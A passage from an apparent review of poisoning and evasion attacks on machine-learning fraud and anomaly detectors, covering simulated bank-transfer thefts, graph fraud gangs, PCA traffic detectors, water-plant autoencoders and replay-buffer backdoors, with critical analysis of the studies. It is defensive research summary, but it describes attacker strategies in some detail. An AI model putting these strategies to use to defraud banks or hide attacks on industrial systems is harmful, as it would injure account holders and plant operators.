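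That experiment comes closest of these to clean-label poisoning of an attack detector, but it differs from the honest purchases at the start of this section. An expert who examined the overwritten fields might no longer call the records benign. The researchers also measured success on malicious records in which they had replaced the same fields, so they were testing a trigger. To use this attack against a bank, a thief would have to put the trigger's values in the fraudulent payment itself.

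## A simulated attack on banking fraud detectors

Paladini and colleagues describe their 2023 simulation as the first study of poisoning attacks on fraud detection. It matches the example of the thief with the €3,000 transfer much more closely than the image experiments in the previous section do, because the simulated thief can only send transfers and hope that the detector accepts them.

### The data and the detectors

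An Italian bank supplied two large sets of transfers, from 2012–13 and 2014–15. Experts had checked both sets by hand, and both contained only legitimate transfers. A third set contained real frauds but had only 627 transfers, so the researchers generated most of the frauds themselves, using a procedure that banking experts had validated. They simulated the attacks in the 2014–15 data, which held 475,767 transfers by 58,508 customers after the frauds were added. About 1% of the transfers were frauds, and at least 87% of those frauds must have been synthetic.

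The synthetic frauds imitate two common schemes. In one, a thief steals a customer's login details and sends money from another device. In the other, malicious software on the customer's own device redirects a transfer the customer is making. The second scheme is harder to notice because the connection looks normal.

Paladini and colleagues attacked six detectors: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, the boosted-tree program XGBoost, a small neural network, and an "active learning" system that combines the random forest with an unsupervised neural network. All six had a recall above 90% on ordinary frauds. Their precision was only 12% to 21%, because the researchers chose settings that catch as much fraud as possible, even if they cause many false alarms. They point out that a detector with these settings is harder to attack than one that flags fewer transactions.

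The simulated bank retrained its detector every week or every two weeks. Each time, it added the new transfers to the old ones and gave recent transfers more weight. A transfer from six months earlier counted about 37% as much as a new one.

### How the simulated thief works

Each simulation lasts two months and has 30 randomly chosen victims. Malicious software on the victims' devices lets the thief read their past transfers and send money in their names. The published results are averages of three simulations.

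The thief also has a surrogate model, a home-made detector that imitates the bank's. The thief tests planned transfers on the surrogate to see whether they are likely to raise an alarm, and the bank never sees the ones that fail.

The attack begins with an evasion phase. The thief plans transfers that fit the victim's habits, lowers the amount if the surrogate flags them, and sends the ones that pass. If the bank's detector flags a transfer, the bank puts the account on hold and the thief loses that victim. The poisoning phase begins once the bank has retrained its detector on the frauds that the detector accepted. The thief then repeats the process with larger sums after each round of retraining.

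Paladini and colleagues tested thieves with three levels of knowledge about the detector. A thief with no knowledge doesn't know its type, its features or the retraining schedule. A thief with partial knowledge knows the features and the schedule. A thief with full knowledge has an exact copy of the detector, which the researchers consider very hard to achieve in practice but useful as a worst case.

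Even the thief with no knowledge gets a lot of help in the simulation. The surrogate is trained on the same bank's transfers from 2012–13, and Paladini and colleagues assume that the thief calculates customer features the same way the bank does. They list the use of the same bank's data as a limitation, because a thief with another bank's data might build a worse surrogate.

The thief follows one of three strategies. In the greedy strategy, the thief takes large sums early in a few transfers, which works well if the bank soon blocks the account. In the conservative strategy, the thief raises the sums slowly to look less suspicious, and so needs access to the account for longer. The medium strategy is a compromise between the two.

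### What the thief stole

The table gives the total stolen from 30 victims, averaged over the three strategies, when the bank retrains every two weeks. The second column shows how many legitimate transfers each detector flagged in a test without an attack.

| Detector | Legitimate transfers flagged | Stolen with no knowledge | Stolen with partial knowledge | Stolen with full knowledge | Victims protected (no knowledge) |
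|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 9.4% | €53,000 | €57,000 | €274,000 | 85% |
| Random forest | 7.3% | €55,000 | €81,000 | €294,000 | 89% |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | €187,000 | €158,000 | €424,000 | 71% |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | €256,000 | €316,000 | €673,000 | 63% |
| Neural network | 4.6% | €267,000 | €276,000 | €502,000 | 59% |
| Support vector machine | 4.4% | €291,000 | €251,000 | €920,000 | 61% |

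Using a single strategy, an attacker with limited knowledge stole between €41,995 (the conservative strategy against the random forest) and €388,342 (the medium strategy against logistic regression). That is between €1,400 and €12,900 per victim. With full knowledge and the greedy strategy, the attacker stole €1,029,231 from customers of the bank that used the support vector machine.

In simulations where the thief had limited knowledge of the detectors, they eventually protected between 53% and 91% of the victims, but the thief kept the money from transfers that went through before the first alert. When the thief had full knowledge, the detectors protected nobody, because the thief had already tested every transfer on an exact copy.

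An attacker with limited knowledge had to plan many frauds for each one the bank accepted. The attacker's surrogate model rejected about nine in ten of these, and the bank's detector then accepted between 49% and 83% of the rest.

Partial knowledge did not help consistently. Against XGBoost and the support vector machine, the thief with partial knowledge stole less on average than the one who knew nothing. Extra knowledge shouldn't reduce what a thief can steal, so these reversals are probably due to chance. Each result comes from three draws of 30 customers, and Paladini and colleagues attribute similar swings elsewhere in their results to which customers the thief happened to pick. Chance could therefore easily explain a difference of a quarter between two totals, but it is a less likely explanation for the fivefold gap between the random forest and the support vector machine.

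### Why some detectors lost less

Paladini and colleagues conclude that the thief did best against "shallower" models, meaning logistic regression, the support vector machine and the neural network. But some detectors may have given better protection partly because they flagged more transfers. When the thief had no knowledge, the more legitimate transfers a detector flagged, the less the thief stole, without exception. The bank handled roughly 3,000 transfers a day, so the active learning system would have raised almost 300 false alarms daily and the support vector machine about 130.

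An earlier study by some of the same researchers allows a fairer comparison because each detector flagged the same share of transfers, the riskiest 1%. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of surrogate in three scenarios, ranging from many smaller frauds per victim to a few large ones. When the thief had no knowledge, the random forest and the active learning system lost the least money in two of the three scenarios, so false alarms can't be the whole explanation.

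A later experiment reversed the order. In a 2021–22 master's thesis, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Ventura attacked eight detectors with a better surrogate and 15 victims per simulation. Two of Paladini's co-authors supervised the thesis. When a cautious thief with no knowledge made transfers within Italy and the bank retrained weekly, losses were highest with the random forest (€1.66 million) and lowest with the support vector machine (€0.49 million).

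In Ventura's results, the amount stolen also depended heavily on the type of transfer. With the same cautious strategy, full knowledge and weekly retraining, the thief stole between €5.6 million and €11.3 million through domestic transfers, but €31,000 to €519,000 through transfers abroad. In several tests, the support vector machine stopped every foreign attack by a thief with no knowledge. Judging by the percentages, only four of the 15 victims were in the foreign group, so these results are not very reliable. A bank could not pick a safe type of model from these three studies.

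### Slow attacks were no safer

Attackers stole more with the greedy strategy than with the conservative one in 17 of the 18 combinations of detector and attacker knowledge that Paladini and colleagues reported, and the greedy strategy was the most profitable of the three in 13. The conservative strategy was more profitable than the greedy one only against the neural network, when the attacker had full knowledge.

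Stealing more slowly did not let the attacker keep more accounts. When the attacker had no knowledge, the average share of victims protected was 72% for the greedy strategy, 70% for the medium one and 72% for the conservative one.

The timing of the alerts suggests why. In 34 of the 36 settings with limited knowledge, at least half of the frauds the detector caught came within the first two weeks, before it had retrained on any of the thief's transfers. The thief's first transfers to a new payee carried most of the risk under every strategy. Once those had passed, taking more money in each round added little risk. The simulation also favours fast theft because it ends after two months, when a conservative thief may only just be reaching large sums.

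This means that a gradual attack on a bank need not be especially slow. Most of the accounts the thief lost were lost to a detector that had not yet been poisoned.

Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference between retraining every week and every two weeks, except for the neural network. With weekly retraining, a thief with full knowledge stole between €728,843 and €913,697, almost double the amount stolen with retraining every two weeks.

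### How few records the thief added

The paper reports the poisoning share in a confusing unit, with figures such as 135.20% under a heading that includes a factor of 10⁻⁴. If this figure means 135.20 ten-thousandths, there were more than 6,000 accepted frauds from 30 victims in two months, which is implausible. If it means 0.01352%, there were about 64. The second reading also fits the arithmetic, because under it the printed averages correspond to almost exact whole numbers of frauds over three simulations (193 in this case).

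On that reading, the detectors accepted 55 to 114 frauds per simulation when the thief had limited knowledge, and 99 to 203 when the thief had full knowledge. The poisoning share was therefore about 0.01% to 0.04%. The extra weight on recent transfers raises the thief's effective share, but not above 0.1%.

A share this small would be useless against the centroid detector described earlier. The formula ν/(1 − ν) shows that 0.04% of the data can move the centre by at most 0.0004 radii on average, whereas the attacker needed a share of 21.6% for the single large purchase.

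One possible explanation is that the tree-based detectors depend mainly on data from similar transfers, and few of the 475,000 transfers resemble a payment from an unfamiliar device to an unfamiliar account. A hundred accepted frauds could be a substantial part of the data on such payments. This explanation is weaker for logistic regression and the linear support vector machine, whose weights depend on the whole data set, yet these two lost more than the tree-based models.

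The thief's records also make up a much larger share of the victims' own histories than of the bank's data. The average customer made only about eight transfers over the whole period, and the thief added between two and seven per victim. If the victims were typical customers, between a fifth and almost half of their recorded transfers were fraudulent by the end. Of the 20 features that all six detectors share, 12 summarise earlier transfers to the same payee, so a thief who reuses a receiving account changes most of the features at once. The simulation assigned payee accounts at random. If it drew a new account for every fraud, the accepted frauds would mainly have affected broader features, such as the customer's total for the week.

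It is also possible that the decision boundary barely moved and the thief kept finding transfers that the original detector would have accepted.

### Did retraining cause the thefts to grow?

When the attacker had limited knowledge, the sum stolen rose by between 21% and 128% a week on average, even as the bank blocked more accounts. Paladini and colleagues attribute this growth to the poisoned detector increasingly treating the attacker's behaviour as normal, though their results are also consistent with other explanations.

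The thief's program tries to steal more money in every round, so thefts would grow even if the detector stayed the same. Accepted frauds also change the customers' histories, which makes later frauds look more normal even without retraining. Finally, the customers whose accounts are still open after two weeks are those whose frauds the detector missed from the start, and it may keep missing them for the same reason.

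To separate these causes, the researchers would have needed a detector that never learns from the thief's transfers. None of their four experiments includes one. A full comparison would have four versions, each retrained on the same honest transfers:

| Accepted frauds in the training data | Accepted frauds in the customer histories | What could make thefts grow |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The thief asks for more |
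| No | Yes | The thief asks for more; altered histories |
| Yes | No | The thief asks for more; a poisoned model |
| Yes | Yes | All three |

Only the last version exists. The difference between the second and last rows would show how much the thief gains from poisoning the model once the histories have changed.

The 2020 study is the closest thing to a baseline without retraining. Carminati and colleagues trained their detectors on transfers from October to January, then attacked them in February without updating them. The next table compares the amounts stolen per victim by a thief with no knowledge of the detector. The 2020 figures come from the scenario with the smallest frauds, and the 2023 figures come from the most profitable strategy against each detector.

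| Detector | 2020, never retrained | 2023, retrained every two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning | €4,200 | €2,100 |
| Random forest | €8,100 | €2,200 |
| XGBoost | €15,800 | €8,800 |
| Neural network | €19,800 | €10,300 |
| Logistic regression | €29,100 | €10,000 |

Against all five detectors, the thief stole more per victim in the 2020 study, which had no retraining, than in the 2023 study. A thief can therefore steal such amounts by evasion alone, so the size of the 2023 thefts is not evidence of poisoning. The comparison doesn't prove that retraining protects a bank, because the 2020 thief tried to take larger sums from the beginning and faced detectors that flagged far fewer transfers.

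In Ventura's thesis, a thief with full knowledge and the cautious strategy stole 3.8 to 5.7 times as much through domestic transfers when the bank retrained weekly instead of every two weeks. The thief raised the sums after each retraining, so weekly retraining allowed about twice as many rounds. The extra rounds, rather than more poison entering through frequent retraining, may explain the difference. Even if a bank has no detector, a thief who doubles the sum every round collects 15 times the first sum in four rounds and 255 times in eight.

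Ventura's thief with no knowledge updated the surrogate every week, however often the bank retrained its detector. Weekly retraining then no longer had an advantage over retraining every two weeks. For the same strategy, losses with weekly retraining ranged from 16% lower to 16% higher across the eight detectors. How often the thief updated the surrogate seems to have mattered more than how often the bank retrained. The detectors were retrained in both cases, so this comparison can't show what would have happened without retraining.

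Retraining may also work against fraudsters. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on attacks against card fraud detectors, points out that fraudsters who find a pattern that works may lose it when the bank updates its model. Any gain from poisoning has to outweigh that loss.

The 2023 simulation shows that detectors accept a series of well-disguised frauds and that the bank then trains the detectors on them. How much this training helped the thief is unknown, and the effect could be small.

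### Complaints, corrections and empty accounts

No customer in the simulation ever complains, so only the detector can stop the thief. This assumption has a large effect because the thief takes most of the money late. If thefts grow by 50% a week, which is slower than in most of these simulations, the last four of eight weeks account for 84% of the total. Victims who read their statements after a month and complained would prevent most of the loss.

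The paper also does not describe bank staff checking a victim's earlier transfers after an alert, as card fraud investigators usually do. The detectors flagged at least one fraud for more than half of the victims, so such checks could have removed much of the poisoned data before the next retraining.

The transfer records contain no account balances, so a simulated thief can keep taking money that a real customer might not have. This is most obvious in Ventura's thesis, where a greedy thief with full knowledge stole €45 million from at most 15 people, an average of at least €3 million each. Totals like this show how much a detector would let through and are not forecasts of real losses.

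Other assumptions probably make the simulated attack harder than a real one. The detectors flagged transactions more readily than usual, and the thief could not target new victims to replace those the bank protected. It is unclear how much these assumptions offset the ones that make the attack easier.

### Could a thief supply enough records?

The same year, Lunghi and colleagues objected that fraudsters can hardly add enough payments to affect a large system, and the simulation doesn't refute this. The simulated thief needed no more than about 200 accepted frauds, but the simulated bank was small. The payment company whose card data Carcillo and colleagues used handles about 200,000 payments a day, more than sixty times as many. To reach the same shares there over two months, fraudsters would need roughly 1,400 to 5,100 accepted frauds. Nobody knows whether the 200 records changed the detector's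 classifications, so the simulation can't show that such a small share is enough.

A thief doesn't need to influence the whole model. In the earlier decision tree example, nine wrongly labelled records were enough to change the verdict in one leaf. Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* reports a small experiment with invented online orders that also supports this point. Forcing a specific wrong prediction took 12 poisoned orders with a support vector machine and 21 with linear regression. The researchers used 100 poisoned orders on each model to reduce its overall accuracy, which fell from 95% to 81.5% for the support vector machine and from 91.5% to 56% for linear regression.

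These numbers can't be applied to a bank, because the data set was small and the attacker used detailed knowledge of the model to calculate the best possible records. In a larger payment system, the region around a thief's target usually contains more honest payments and more known frauds, so the number of poisoned records needed should grow with the size of the system. That number stays small only if the target is a rare kind of payment. A thief would want a kind that is also lucrative, but other fraudsters have already tried the lucrative kinds, so the bank has examples of them.

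Access to victims also limits the number of records. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi and colleagues object that earlier attacks on bank detectors rely on malicious software to read the victim's transaction history, which is much harder to arrange than stealing or copying a card. Paladini's thief needs the same access. Many card fraud detectors also use features of the payment terminal, which a thief could influence only by controlling the terminal as well. The *FRAUD-RLA* attack needs neither the history nor a surrogate, and learns only from which frauds the system accepts. However, it is an evasion attack, so it does not aim to change the model.

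The volume objection is therefore strong for a large card processor that trains one model on everybody's payments, weaker for a small bank, and weakest for a model of a single customer.

### Detectors that use a network of accounts

Some fraud detectors score an account partly on its connections. They represent users, reviews or insurance claims as the nodes of a graph and draw edges between nodes that share something, such as an author. A graph neural network then combines each node's features with those of its neighbours to produce the fraud score.

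Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) describe *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* as the first study of attacks on fraud detectors that use these networks. They simulated gangs trying to hide several fraudulent nodes at once in cases of spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud. The gang can't alter existing records, but it can add new nodes, such as extra accounts or reviews, and connect them to the graph. It knows the graph and some of the labels, and tests its plans on a surrogate model.

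The detector learns its parameters θ* from the original graph G. The gang then adds a limited number of nodes and edges, producing a new graph G′. It chooses these additions so that the detector, still with parameters θ*, classifies as benign as many of the gang's fraudulent nodes as possible. Choi and colleagues' method plans all the new nodes together instead of one after another. On five graphs built from real data, it outperformed earlier methods of adding nodes.

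This is evasion because θ* doesn't change. Its effect resembles that of accepted fraud on customer histories, but it can spread further in a graph because a new account can alter the scores of several neighbours at once.

The attack would become poisoning if the operator later retrained the detector on G′ with the added nodes labelled benign. Choi and colleagues did not test this, so their results don't show whether the gang's advantage would grow or fade after retraining. The question also matters for money laundering, where investigators look for networks of accounts. But a laundering network has to move money through its accounts, so it is less free to invent connections than a network of fake reviewers is. None of Choi and colleagues' three settings involves laundering, so their success rates don't show how well the attack would work there.

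### Evidence from outside the simulations

All of these attacks took place on researchers' computers. Paladini and colleagues cite no case in which criminals changed a bank's detector by feeding it frauds that it accepted as legitimate, and no independent group seems to have repeated their experiment. The closest follow-up, Ventura's thesis, comes from the same university. In May 2026, that university's record for the Paladini paper listed only four Scopus citations.

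The lack of a published case is weak evidence that no attack has happened. A bank may not recognise an attack, because the accepted frauds look legitimate in its records. It also has little reason to publish any attack it does find. Lunghi and colleagues describe confidentiality as a significant obstacle to sharing results in fraud research generally.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary thieves don't work this way. The *FRAUD-RLA* paper cites earlier research in which most fraudsters seemed to ignore the cardholder's habits before their first fraud with a stolen card, whereas Paladini's thief studies each victim in advance. Carminati and colleagues also doubted that their attack would be easy to carry out, because banks guard the data needed for a surrogate. Even their most profitable scenario against the random forest led to an alert for 68% of the victims when the thief had no knowledge.

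Real detectors can nevertheless be easy to evade. Carminati and colleagues also tested BankSealer, a system in use at the bank they worked with, and a simulated thief with no knowledge of the detector got 75% to 95% of frauds past it. They had kept the bank analysts' settings, which mainly treated transfers from abroad as suspicious. The test covered only one system and used synthetic frauds, but it suggests that the first step of a gradual attack, getting a fraud accepted, would have been possible at a real bank.

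Outside banking, people already manipulate systems that learn from their users. According to Help Net Security, many online services sell fake likes, followers and reviews, which influence what recommendation systems promote. This works because accounts cost little and there is rarely a victim who demands a correction. A thief who poisons a bank's detector has to use other people's accounts, and each accepted fraud gives the account's owner a reason to complain.

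## Gradual poisoning of network and industrial anomaly detectors

Network traffic and industrial sensor readings, such as the water level in a tank, have no equivalent of the bank customer who may notice a fraud and complain, so someone who poisons a network or industrial detector only has to get past the detector and the staff who watch it. The attacker may also control a computer or sensor that supplies data all day, while a thief at a bank can add only a few transfers a week.

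### A traffic detector based on principal components

A denial-of-service attack floods a victim with traffic. On the main links of a large network, such a flood can disappear among everything else the links carry. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, studied a detector that looks for floods on all the links together. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, and works in four steps:

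1. Every five minutes, the detector records the traffic on each link and subtracts that link's average. The results form a vector y.
2. From a week of these vectors, it finds the K directions with the most variation. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few directions describe most of it. On the network that Rubinstein and colleagues used, four directions were enough for 54 link measurements.
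3. These directions span the normal subspace. The detector splits each new vector into a part that lies in the subspace and a residual, yₐ, that does not.
4. It raises an alarm if ‖yₐ‖² > Q, where Q is a threshold calculated from the residuals in the training data.

Suppose a network has two links. Traffic on both rises and falls together, between 10 units below average and 10 units above, so the measurements, taken relative to each link's average, lie close to the line y = x. The detector flags any measurement more than 5 units from this line. An attacker plans a flood that adds 10 units to the second link. This would move the measurements about 7.1 units (10/√2) from the line, so the detector would flag the flood.

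In the weeks before the flood, the attacker sends extra traffic, which Rubinstein and colleagues call chaff, over the second link. The attacker sends no chaff at the quietest time and the most at the busiest, so the traffic on that link varies more and the detector learns a steeper line. In the first week, the attacker can add at most 7.1 units at the busiest time without raising an alarm. The steeper line then lets the attacker add more in the second week.

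| Weeks of chaff | Slope of the line | Distance of the flood from the line | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 7.1 | flagged |
| 1 | 1.35 | 5.9 | flagged |
| 2 | 1.77 | 4.9 | passes |

The decision boundary is two lines parallel to the line for normal traffic, and both tilt with it. An attacker therefore only needs to add variation in the direction of the planned flood, rather than move the average towards the target as with the centre-based detectors described earlier.

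### The boiling frog experiments

Rubinstein and colleagues tested the attack on traffic from Abilene, a 12-node research network in the United States. The traffic from one node to another is a flow, and Abilene had 144 of them. The attacker added chaff to one flow for a week, and the detector then retrained on that week's traffic. The researchers simulated a flood in every five-minute period of the following week.

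Without chaff, 3.67% of the floods passed. When chaff raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10%, an attacker who knew only the current traffic on their own link got 28% of floods through. An attacker who knew the current and future traffic on every link got 38% through with the same amount of chaff, and more than 90% with about 30% extra traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues included this second attacker as a limiting case, because nobody is likely to know this much. A year earlier, in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues had measured a 24% evasion rate with 10% extra traffic. They also found that using more principal components did not protect the detector.

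In the gradual version, called a boiling frog attack, the attacker adds a little chaff in the first week and more in each later week. The detector removes whatever it flags and retrains on the rest. After three weeks of poisoning, half of the floods evaded detection when traffic grew by 5% a week, and more than 70% did when it grew by 15%.

Each week's detector trains only on the previous week's data, so older chaff affects it only indirectly, by weakening the detector that filtered that data. With growth of 1%, 2% or 5% a week, the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff throughout. With 15% growth, it rejected much more at first, but after a month the rejection rate had fallen to the same level as in the slower attacks.

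To get half of the floods through after a single week of poisoning, the attacker had to add enough chaff to raise traffic by about 18%. According to *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, boiling frog attacks need significantly less chaff. But weekly growth compounds, so at 5% a week, traffic is 5% above normal in the first week, 10% in the second and 16% in the third, which is not far below 18%. Over the three weeks, the attacker would send more chaff in total than in the one-week attack. The main advantage of going slowly is that traffic never jumps suddenly.

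The two results also come from different data. Rubinstein and colleagues ran the one-week attack on real Abilene traffic, but for the boiling frog attack they generated artificial traffic with the same pattern every week. The real traffic changed so much over six months that the PCA detector did not work consistently even without an attacker. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues also found such detectors difficult to tune in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that steady traffic should be the easy case for PCA, so its failure there is strong evidence of a weakness. But the three-week figure may not apply to a real network, where ordinary changes could hide the chaff or undo its effect.

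### ANTIDOTE

Poisoned data can easily skew PCA because PCA measures variation by squaring distances, which gives extreme values great influence. Rubinstein and colleagues designed an alternative, ANTIDOTE, which instead uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their own median.

The nine traffic measurements −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2 have a standard deviation of 1.2 and a median absolute deviation (MAD) of 1. If an attacker raises the last two to 10, the standard deviation rises to 4.7, but the MAD stays at 1.

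ANTIDOTE searches for the directions in which the median absolute deviation (MAD) is largest and treats those as normal. It also uses medians to set the alarm threshold. PCA's usual threshold is based on a Gaussian distribution of residuals, but the actual residuals included more extreme values, so ANTIDOTE fits a distribution with heavier tails.

In one example with 35% poisoning, the main direction of ordinary PCA shifted far towards the target flow, while ANTIDOTE's shifted noticeably less. Across the experiments, ANTIDOTE let fewer floods through, rejected more of the chaff and protected nearly all of the 144 flows. Its advantage grew with the amount of poison. Without poisoning, its error rates on this network differed little from those of PCA.

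An attacker needs to control half of the data to move a MAD as far as they like, but can move it to a limited extent with less. Medians are most useful against a few extreme records and should help less when an attacker makes small changes to a large share of the data.

### Autoencoders in a water plant

Industrial detectors monitor physical processes. An attacker who wants a water tank to overflow, for example, can make its sensor report a low level so the controller keeps the pumps running. The detector receives the same false reading as the controller and should flag it because it doesn't fit the other signals.

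Many of these detectors are autoencoders, neural networks that compress a short sequence of readings and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal operation reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly. At each moment k, the detector takes the largest reconstruction error among all signals:

r_k = max |reconstructed reading − real reading|

The detector raises an alarm only if r_k stays above a threshold τ for a whole detection window, which prevents false alarms from brief spikes. In most of the experiments below, τ was 0.2 on a scale where a signal's normal range is 1.

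Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried to poison such a detector in two ways. One of them, interpolation, starts from a normal signal and moves it in steps towards the planned false signal. If the detector flags the new signal, the attacker takes a smaller step. If the signal passes, the detector retrains on it, and the attacker takes the next step from there. This continues until the planned signal passes or the steps become too small to matter.

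The back-gradient method instead works on the two-level optimisation described earlier. A neural network has too many parameters for the attacker to replace training with a set of equations, so the attacker runs the training steps backwards to calculate how a small change in the poisoned signal would affect the final model's error on the planned attack. The attacker then changes the signal in the direction that reduces this error.

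In both methods, the attacker knows everything about the detector and controls one sensor. As in the attacks on banks, each poisoned signal has to pass the current detector first. The poisoned detector must also raise no alarms on normal data, because the staff would notice them.

### Two papers with opposite conclusions

Kravchik and Shabtai used data from SWaT, a small water treatment plant in Singapore that researchers built for security tests. The data cover seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. They chose ten attacks that falsify sensor readings. At full size, none of them got past the detector, even with poisoning. When they made the false readings less extreme, four got past, though one of these needed no poisoning. Adding two related signals to the detector stopped the other three. They concluded that detectors of this kind "cannot easily be manipulated".

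*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, by the same two researchers and Battista Biggio, applied the same two methods to the same plant but got a different result.

| | Kravchik and Shabtai | Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | Ten, on level, flow and pressure sensors | Seven, on level sensors |
| Size of the false readings | 0.58 to 22.6 | 0.83 to 1 |
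| Source of the attack signals | Recorded attacks | Similar changes applied to normal recordings |
| Signals in the detector | Two, or four in follow-up tests | Three or four |
| Successful poisoning | None at full size, three at reduced size | Six or seven by interpolation, four to six by the back-gradient method |

The later experiment was easier for the attacker in some respects. It left out the most extreme attacks, including one with a false reading more than 20 times the normal range. The attack signals also came from normal recordings, because the dataset doesn't show what the sensors would have read without the attack.

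The number of signals does not explain the difference, because for two attacks on the first tank, the detectors in both papers used the same four signals, yet poisoning failed in the first paper and worked in the second. The researchers had also changed the data scaling and the retraining procedure, and no experiment shows which change mattered. The first paper's general conclusion was too strong, because a similar detector in the same plant could be poisoned under other settings.

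The results still agree that large changes can require a lot of poison. On artificial signals, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai often needed several times as much poisoned data as there was original training data. An attacker at a bank could never supply that much, but one who controls a sensor can falsify every reading it sends. That attacker is limited by time and by the chance that an operator looks at the readings. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai also note that natural changes in the plant could make the poison ineffective during a long attack.

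### Eleven detectors with contaminated training data

Attack data can also enter the training set through faulty labels or altered archives, without passing the detector first. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested this on SWaT in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. They trained 11 detectors on normal records and added attack records equal to 1% to 10% of that number, chosen either at random or by how close they were to the average normal record. In a third test, they added random noise to normal records, which had little effect. The table shows the worst result across all the tests for eight of the detectors.

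| Detector | What it measures | F1, clean data | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction error over 30 readings | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Density compared with nearby records | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error for one reading | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest record | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a learned boundary | 0.81 | 0.75 |
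| PCA | Distance from the main directions | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histograms | How rare the value of each signal is | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits isolate the record | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Contamination generally did the most damage to the detectors that were most accurate on clean data. For most of the detectors, about 12% of the test records were attacks, so flagging every record would give an F1 score of 0.22. At their worst, the two methods based on nearby records scored no higher than that.

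At a contamination level of 1%, the nearest-neighbour detector had already fallen to about 0.34. It was trained on 50,000 records, of which roughly 500 would have been attack records, an average of 14 for each of the 36 attacks on the plant. The detector needs only five similar records to accept a new one. The test probably exaggerates this weakness, because Ozbek and colleagues split the data at random for all detectors except the LSTM autoencoder. Readings taken seconds apart during the same attack could end up in both the training and test data.

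PCA lost little accuracy in Ozbek and colleagues' experiments, although Rubinstein and colleagues had poisoned it easily. Rubinstein's attacker designed the chaff to add variation in one particular direction, whereas Ozbek and colleagues added records from many different attacks without adapting them to the detector. A detector that withstands untargeted contamination can still fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

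Research on network traffic also found no simple link between accuracy and robustness. In *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022) trained six neural detectors on data with up to 12% attack records. On the most recent of their three datasets, one detector's F1 score fell from 0.62 to 0.25. Another's barely changed, but it started at only 0.33. DUAD, a detector that tries to remove unusual records from its own training data, had a score that stayed at about 0.92 on one dataset but fell from 0.68 to 0.44 on the most recent one.

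### Replay buffers

Most of the detectors described so far are no longer affected by poisoned records once those records leave the retraining window. Some newer detectors keep old examples, because a neural network that learns only from the latest attacks tends to lose its ability to recognise earlier ones. Their operators store a sample of past records in a replay buffer and mix them into every update.

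*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) tested a supervised intrusion detector of this type on a public set of network records. The detector reached 99.9% accuracy after four rounds of training with the buffer, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% without the buffer.

The researchers then reversed the labels of the examples stored in the buffer. This reduced accuracy to 0.5%, the same as having no buffer. They report this result for a "budget" of 1%, which seems to be the size of the buffer rather than the share of labels that were wrong.

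An operator would notice such a collapse immediately, but a second attack was harder to notice. The researchers planted a trigger in the timing of network packets, which an attacker can control by sending packets faster or slower. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but the detector misclassified 95% to 100% of the malicious traffic that carried the trigger.

Both attacks change the buffer directly, so they don't show how easily an outsider could corrupt it by sending traffic. But if the detector accepts an attack as harmless and the operator stores it in the buffer, that record can affect every later version of the model until the operator removes or replaces it. With weekly retraining on the most recent four weeks of data, a bad record affects only about four versions.

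### What makes a detector hard to move

An attack that looks very different from normal data is harder to hide, whatever the detector. Kravchik and Shabtai tested this with artificial waves. When the false signal rose above the wave's normal peak, they could not hide any significant attack from a detector that used short, overlapping sequences. Poisoning worked much better when the false signal changed the lowest part of the wave and stayed within the normal range. The planned reading was wrong only for that point in the cycle, and the detector's training data already included similar values from other points.

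Longer input sequences also helped against poisoning. In the later paper, interpolation needed one poisoned signal to hide an attack on the first tank when the autoencoder's input was two readings long, but 32 when it was 30 readings long. With a longer sequence, the attacker has to keep more readings consistent with one another. The average F1 score fell only slightly, from 0.85 for single readings to 0.82 for sequences of 40. Length gives less protection if poisoned data doesn't have to get past the detector. The LSTM autoencoder that Ozbek and colleagues tested also used sequences of 30 readings, and its F1 score halved when they added 1% attack records.

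The amount of training data also matters. Kravchik and Shabtai found that the number of poisoned signals an attacker needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set. The PCA detector is at a disadvantage because it learns from a single week of data.

Additional signals help if the attacker can't falsify them and they depend on the signal the attacker controls. A false water level then has to fit the measured flow and the state of the pumps. Unrelated extra dimensions may not help, and they made one of Kloft and Laskov's centre-based detectors easier to move. The conflicting results from SWaT show that even related signals don't always prevent poisoning.

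Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai also combined two autoencoders, one for sequences of two readings and one for sequences of 22, and raised an alarm if either detected an anomaly. On artificial signals, hiding a change of 0.5 took eight poisoned signals with the first detector alone, five with the second and 62 with both. With both, the attacker had to find signals that neither detector would flag. Lowering the threshold also made poisoning harder, and on SWaT the researchers could reduce it from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms.

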